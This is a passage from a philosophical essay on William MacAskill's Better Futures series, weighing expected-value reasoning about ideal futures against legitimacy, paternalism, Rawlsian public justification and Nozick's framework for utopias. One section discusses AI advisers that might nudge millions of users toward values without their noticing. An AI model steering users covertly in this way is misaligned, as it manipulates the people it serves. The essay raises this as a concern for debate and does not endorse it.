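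Moorhouse answers two versions of this worry. The first is that the strategy most likely to reach a great future could be worse on average than its alternatives, for instance if it meant giving one group enormous power and hoping that the group had the right values. Moorhouse agrees that this is a danger. He recommends asking whether an action makes great futures more likely only as a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value, so we should drop the rule when it favors an action with lower expected value. The second is that the action with the highest expected value may itself usually end badly. He is sympathetic to this too, and replies that the action with the highest expected value need not be the right one to take.

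He hopes the two approaches will recommend similar things in practice. Preventing a small group from seizing power, for example, is good on both. Rafael answers with Gerald Gaus's argument that the two can recommend opposite things. Gaus (2018) restates the argument in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, saying that if the justice of each institution depends on which others exist alongside it, we almost certainly have to choose between nearby improvements and the ideal.

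Holbo (2016) explains the idea with mountains in *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*. Gaus roughly advises someone who wants to get as high as possible to climb the mountain they are on, since they probably can't see the highest one from there. According to the Niskanen Center's *Political Idealism Leads Us Astray*, someone who always goes up may get stuck on a minor peak, but Gaus still thinks always going up is the better rule.

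Suppose a society's institutions are worth 40. Small reforms would certainly raise that to 60, and after that no small reform would help. Those reforms lead away from the best arrangement, which the society can reach only by first dismantling some things that work. If it tries, it ends up with 100 if it succeeds and 20 if it gets stuck. Aiming at the ideal has the higher expected value only if the chance of success is above 50%. If the ideal is worth 1,000 instead, a chance of just over 4% is enough.

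The value of the ideal matters here because reaching it is one of the possible results. Subtracting 40 from every number, to measure only improvements on the present, would not change the answer. Gaus mainly questions how well we know the other numbers. We can judge small reforms by what similar ones have done, but both the value of a distant arrangement and the chance of reaching it are largely guesses. When we multiply an enormous guessed value by a tiny guessed probability, an error in either can change the decision.

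Wiens (2017), writing about Gaus's book, warns that a metaphor can hide parts of a subject if people let it define the subject. A climber can usually come back down from a minor peak, but a society may not be able to. Gaus is also concerned with justice in political institutions, and that landscape may not closely resemble the landscape of all possible futures.

Rafael would like society to settle somewhere very good and "resilient", but he and MacAskill could really disagree about resilience. A society that is hard to dislodge from a good arrangement may also be hard to move to a better one. Suppose a permanent constitution would guarantee the freedom and abundance of common-sense utopia but forbid anyone to settle other stars. Without it, there is a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. Someone who values common-sense utopia 0.8 times as much as the best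 feasible future should want the constitution, and someone who values it 0.1 times as much should oppose it.

A constitution that each generation had to renew would ease the conflict, but it would protect common-sense utopia less securely, since any generation could let it lapse. MacAskill proposes explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open.

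## Are theorists entitled to find fault with futures people would choose?

Suppose the people of common-sense utopia vote by a large majority never to settle another star. Vera, a totalist who lives among them, thinks they are throwing away nearly all the value humanity could achieve. She might only conclude that they are making a terrible mistake, or she might also give speeches and write books to change their minds. Or she might secretly launch spacecraft and settle the galaxy against their wishes.

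Judging a future deficient is different from persuading people to reject it, and both are different from imposing another future on them. The three are easy to confuse, and then criticising a future sounds like a first step towards taking it away from people. John Stuart Mill distinguished them in *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that a man's own good is a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to compel him.

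It is hard to object to theorists merely for judging futures. Vera's neighbours also judge their world when they call it nearly perfect, and a critic who says that a future is good enough if people would choose it is judging by the standard of choice. That standard has its own difficulties, since a digital servant designed to enjoy its work would choose to go on serving.

### Paternalism and legitimacy

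Paternalism means interfering with people against their will for their own good, as when the law makes motorcyclists wear helmets. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind other people. An occupying army could lack legitimacy even if it gave the country excellent roads.

Vera's spacecraft wouldn't be paternalistic, because she isn't trying to improve her neighbours' lives. She minds that billions of galaxies would stay empty, and she would mind just as much if everyone at home were perfectly happy. If an objective-list theorist thought the neighbours' happiness was shallow and put a drug in the water to make them more curious, that would be paternalistic. Both would be acting without legitimacy, because neither has any right to decide for everyone else. But if they only published their opinions, they would be neither paternalistic nor acting without legitimacy.

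Some readers of the Better Futures essays do go from judging people's choices to arguing for overriding them. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* concludes that if you are almost certain people won't converge on the correct moral views, you should try to make your own views determine the future. This follows only if you may do whatever produces the most value, and if you have good reason to trust your views over everyone else's.

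MacAskill rejects the first assumption, saying he doesn't claim that people should maximise the good whatever the means. He and Moorhouse also decline to discuss futures in which people with the right moral view get their way by force, because they see no reason to expect those people to win. Since that reason concerns only who is likely to win, it offers little reassurance about a totalist who has the military power to prevail.

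### Whose values frame the question

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that a small and unrepresentative group has set the terms on which scholars study humanity's future. Both worked at research centres in this field. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that combines total utilitarianism with the beliefs that there is value in humans becoming something more than human and that we must sometimes choose whatever is likely to be best in the very long run. They point out that, under the approach's original definition of existential risk, extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress are both existential catastrophes.

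Cremer and Kemp wrote four years before *No Easy Eutopia*, but their example resembles common-sense utopia, and many people would be shocked to see either classed with disaster. They grant that an unrepresentative view could still be correct. They object to relying on it exclusively, and they say experts need strong arguments to dismiss the public's moral intuitions. So a theorist may find fault with a popular future if the arguments are good enough.

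These theorists are scholars, not decision-makers, but they can influence the powerful without first persuading the public. Cremer and Kemp say that the field has received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists, that its ideas have appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General, and that a think tank passes its advice to the British government. In a later version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the approach serves the interests of elites who are contributing to existential risk. If this is true, it is a reason to check the arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that any of them fail.

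Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) makes a stronger accusation, that MacAskill and his movement have claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. The post infers this from his claim that people can shape the values of future society. But religious reformers and abolitionists also believed that values can be shaped and wrote books in the hope of shaping them, and they claimed authority over other people only when they tried to compel them.

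Handing the question to the public wouldn't automatically solve the problem. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects (2025)* examines the proposal that the public should choose the moral rules for AI systems. It grants that rule by experts may be biased, but says that critics have to estimate this risk and show that democratic methods avoid it. Some supporters argue that large groups are better than experts at finding the moral truth, but this may not fit well with the deep moral uncertainty that made them favour democracy.

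A vote among everyone alive today would be much more representative than a seminar in Oxford, but it would still exclude nearly everyone the decision affects. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) point out in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that future people can't defend their interests through politics or markets.

### Reasons citizens could accept

John Rawls gave the best-known account of when political power is legitimate. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that the state should decide its most basic questions only on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. Philosophers call this public justification. On this account, a legislator can't appeal to the truth of totalism to defend a law that commits society to settling the galaxy, just as she can't appeal to God's will to defend an established church. But she could argue that settling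 other planets would protect everyone's descendants if disaster struck Earth.

Rawls's requirement doesn't rule out Vera's books, because he thought people should be free to argue for their whole outlook in places such as universities and churches. The requirement may also count against her neighbours. A permanent ban on leaving would bind descendants who might want to leave, and the neighbours would owe them reasons they could accept. The ban would be hard to justify if the only reason was that the present majority liked things as they were.

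Critics of Rawls reply that much depends on who counts as reasonable, and that someone has to decide this. His requirement also does little for people who will never exist, because nobody can owe them a justification, yet they make up almost the whole loss on a linear view. Schmidt and Barrett conclude that the conflicts between longtermism and values such as legitimacy and democracy are less clear-cut than they seem, and that some political values might even support longtermism.

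Isaiah Berlin was more worried about what people will do for the sake of an ideal. In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), he blamed much of history's political slaughter on the belief in a final state where all good things fit together. He later explained in "The Pursuit of the Ideal" that anyone who really believed such a state was possible would think any sacrifice justified to reach it.

The linear view's arithmetic looks very similar. On that view, even a tiny chance of the best feasible future is worth more than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, so if Vera goes by expected value alone, she should be willing to destroy a common-sense utopia to gain such a chance.

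MacAskill answers that he doesn't want to abandon common sense, especially where abstract arguments recommend something that seems wrong or harmful. This answers Berlin's worry if the limits on what people may do are firm. But many philosophers think such limits can be overridden when enough is at stake, so that it could be right to kill one innocent person to save a city. Someone who holds both that belief and a linear view will find that enough is nearly always at stake. A defender of the linear view must therefore say either that some limits are absolute or that empty galaxies are not a reason to override them.

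MacAskill advises us to presume that we know next to nothing about the best feasible futures. This presumption makes it harder to justify sacrificing people for a particular ideal, but a ruler could still sacrifice them to keep the unknown ideal achievable.

### A standard that people probably won't meet

On a fussy view, people will almost certainly fall far short of the best unless someone aims at it. The philosopher David Estlund has argued that a standard can be sound even if people are unlikely to meet it. Hall (2016), in *Skepticism about unconstrained utopianism*, describes Estlund's example of a man who says he isn't required to stop dumping his rubbish by the side of the road because he can't bring himself to stop. But he would succeed if he tried and didn't give up, so he is able to stop, and his unwillingness doesn't excuse him.

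Estlund (2020), in *Replies to critics*, makes a similar point about whole societies. He finds it hard to believe that a society full of vicious and incurable racism could be perfectly just so long as its institutions were the right ones for coping with the racism. That would follow if justice demanded only the best institutions we could have given what people will in fact do.

This helps Vera answer anyone who dismisses the best feasible future because people will probably never reach it, but it doesn't show that her standard is right. The man's neighbours can reasonably complain about the rubbish, whereas people who stay around their own star may have wronged nobody.

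Estlund also distinguishes what we should all do together from what some of us should do when the rest won't cooperate. For example, we might be required to build certain institutions and comply with them, but have no duty to build them if people won't comply. So even if Vera is right that everyone together ought to settle the galaxy, it doesn't follow that she should launch the spacecraft alone.

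Hall is sceptical of theories that begin from morally perfect people. G. A. Cohen imagines a camping trip on which everyone shares the canoes and fishing rods, and uses it to argue for socialism. Jason Brennan imagines a village of cartoon characters, including Mickey Mouse, who own property, trade fairly and help anyone in need, and uses it to argue for capitalism. Hall argues that each story shows only that some possible society could live well by the story's principles.

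A similar doubt applies to comparisons between common-sense utopia and the best feasible future, because a theorist can choose what to imagine as the best future. Common-sense utopia may look poor compared with a universe of deep friendships, but much better compared with a universe of blissful computers the size of sugar cubes.

The comparison can also affect people's motivation. Estlund admits that high ideals may leave people resigned or demoralised, but he thinks aiming too low has dangers too.

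### Persuasion that goes too far

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* responds to MacAskill's "saturationism", a theory on which further lives add less and less value once there are enough similar ones. The essay criticises his method, saying that he treats the best future as something a theorist can derive. It argues that people learn what is worth wanting by trying different ways of life, which Mill called experiments in living, and by arguing with one another. It also cites Karl Popper's point that we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow.

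Popper's point applies to approving of a future as much as to criticizing it. If nobody can anticipate what future people will learn to value, nobody can be sure that common-sense utopia is close to the best. The essay itself accepts that some futures are much better than others.

In a reply to a reader, its author says that it is fine to argue for a vision of the future, but a mistake to put your preferences into a formula and present the result as a derivation. The author credits MacAskill with being open about this. Cremer and Kemp similarly prefer theorists to state their values, because readers can then reject those values more easily. Moorhouse and MacAskill do this fairly well when they say that the numerical values they assign to common-sense utopia are made up, though a reader who remembers only "a tiny fraction" might still think that someone had measured it.

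Persuasion is more troubling when one side has far more influence than the other. In an 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin tells MacAskill that the idea of an AI with an agenda to improve its users gives many people the creeps. Wiblin adds that even people who like one AI's values might not want to use an AI programmed by people with very different ones. MacAskill replies that AI advisers should help people reflect on their values without promoting any particular moral theory. He thinks the advisers could often nudge people in ways that those people would themselves consider better for them. He also agrees that a few people at a handful of companies now make these choices.

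Nudging people for their own good without being asked is at least close to paternalism. Vera's book would sit in a library beside books with opposing views, whereas an adviser that millions of people trust with their private decisions faces much less opposition, and its users may not notice it steering them. The adviser would be easier to defend if it told users it was nudging them and let them turn the nudges off.

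### Whether viatopia takes sides

MacAskill's main alternative to a fixed ideal is viatopia. *Forethought's Viatopia (2026)* describes it as a halfway stage from which society is heading towards a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future will be like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know where they want to go. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims for a chosen end state, and with "protopianism", which tackles the most urgent problems one by one, similar to the local improvement Gaus recommends.

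Rawls thought that rational people want certain primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, whatever else they want. MacAskill proposes similar goods for societies, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would also keep many options open, encourage people to reflect and try to ensure that better arguments win.

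Whether a society is a viatopia depends on the standards that people dispute. According to a note in the newsletter version, *Forethought's What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a viatopia is a society with an expected value at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The permanent constitution that guarantees common-sense utopia therefore creates a viatopia if common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, but not if it is worth 0.1.

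The open society in that example had a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. It is worth 0.6 on both views, so it counts as a viatopia on both, even though MacAskill's list includes very low risk. An easygoing person who gave up the constitution to keep options open would lose 0.2, a fifth of the value of the best feasible future.

The list of goods isn't neutral either. A community that wants to farm quietly forever has little use for more technology, and Cremer and Kemp ask why people who care about virtue, freedom or equality should dread a future without industry. Someone who thinks it wrong to settle space doesn't want to preserve that option. Cremer and Kemp raise this problem for the "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which humanity would debate what to do next. To decide which options to preserve, people must already have some idea of which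 futures would be dystopias. Cremer and Kemp do think nearly everyone could agree to avoid extinction.

Pursuing viatopia can take resources from people who want something else. MacAskill's example is whether to accelerate AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow down and invest in wisdom and security. He warns that protopianism might lead us to sacrifice long-term flourishing for short-term wins. But for someone who is dying, a cure next year is much more than a short-term win. Setting aside distant galaxies, by contrast, would take almost nothing from most people alive today.

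A commenter on a forum copy of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* asks where viatopia and protopianism would give different advice, since protopians also want abundance and safety. They also suggest that well-regulated markets could lead to viatopia, because markets let a good future emerge without anyone designing it. Another commenter replies that an efficient market can leave billions in poverty unless somebody also redistributes wealth. So a process with no planned result can still favour those who start with the most.

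### Who ends the discussion

In *Why Viatopia is Important*, MacAskill also discusses how a society might reach viatopia by putting off major decisions, for instance by repeatedly extending a global constitutional convention as people find more to consider. Each extension would leave the existing arrangements in place, so anyone who benefited from them would have a reason to ask for more time.

If a majority could end the convention, a minority might lose for good just as its arguments were gaining ground. But if everyone had to agree to end it, it might never end. Suppose each of a hundred groups had an independent 95% chance of being satisfied that the discussion was complete. The chance that all of them were satisfied would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

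One reader of the newsletter suggests that society should never settle on a final answer. This would leave room to correct mistakes, but never deciding what to do with the galaxies would in effect mean leaving them empty. Another complains that "we" could never have such a productive discussion, because most of us are unwilling or unable to. Cremer and Kemp also ask who "we" are when Toby Ord writes about steering humanity to safety. MacAskill suggests that with the help of superintelligence, people might not need to reflect for very long, but someone would still have to decide when to stop reflecting.

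The Better Futures series deliberately leaves out the related question of whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process. MacAskill's later definition allows for such a requirement because it counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome. Someone could then say that a future can't be near-best if a dictator seized power to create it, however kind the dictator was.

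If legitimacy is only one part of a future's value, a dictator's seizure of power may still count as an improvement. Suppose common-sense utopia is worth 0.1, and a dictator could replace it with a future that would be worth 1 if it had come about fairly. If the seizure of power takes away 0.6, the dictator's future is still worth 0.4, four times as much as common-sense utopia. The loss would have to be more than 0.9 for the dictator's future to be worse. Someone who thinks nobody may seize power, whatever the results, doesn't need to put a number on the loss.

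### A framework for many utopias

Robert Nozick's proposal in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) requires much less agreement, and MacAskill mentions it as one possible form of viatopia. Different communities would pursue different visions of the good life, and anyone could leave a community. The framework rules out only the use of force to impose a vision on others. Nozick distinguished three kinds of utopians: those who would force everyone into one kind of community, those who would only try to persuade everyone to live in it, and those who just want it to exist for people who like it.

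Under this framework, Vera's neighbours could stay around their star, and she could leave with anyone she persuaded to join her. Both sides could then get nearly everything they wanted, as in the earlier trade over distant galaxies. But her neighbours couldn't stop her from going, so the framework would disappoint anyone who wanted the rest of space left alone.

The right to leave also protects some people better than others. Children don't choose where they grow up, a person in a distant galaxy may have nowhere else to go, and engineers could design a being that never wanted to leave. MacAskill has proposed a similar world, where he hopes free choice would lead the best societies to win out over time. But a community grows by attracting people, and comfort may attract them more than what is most valuable.

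Nozick accepted that some central authority might have to stop communities from invading one another or holding members against their will. An authority that could do this across billions of galaxies would be immensely powerful, and people would need to agree on who should control it.
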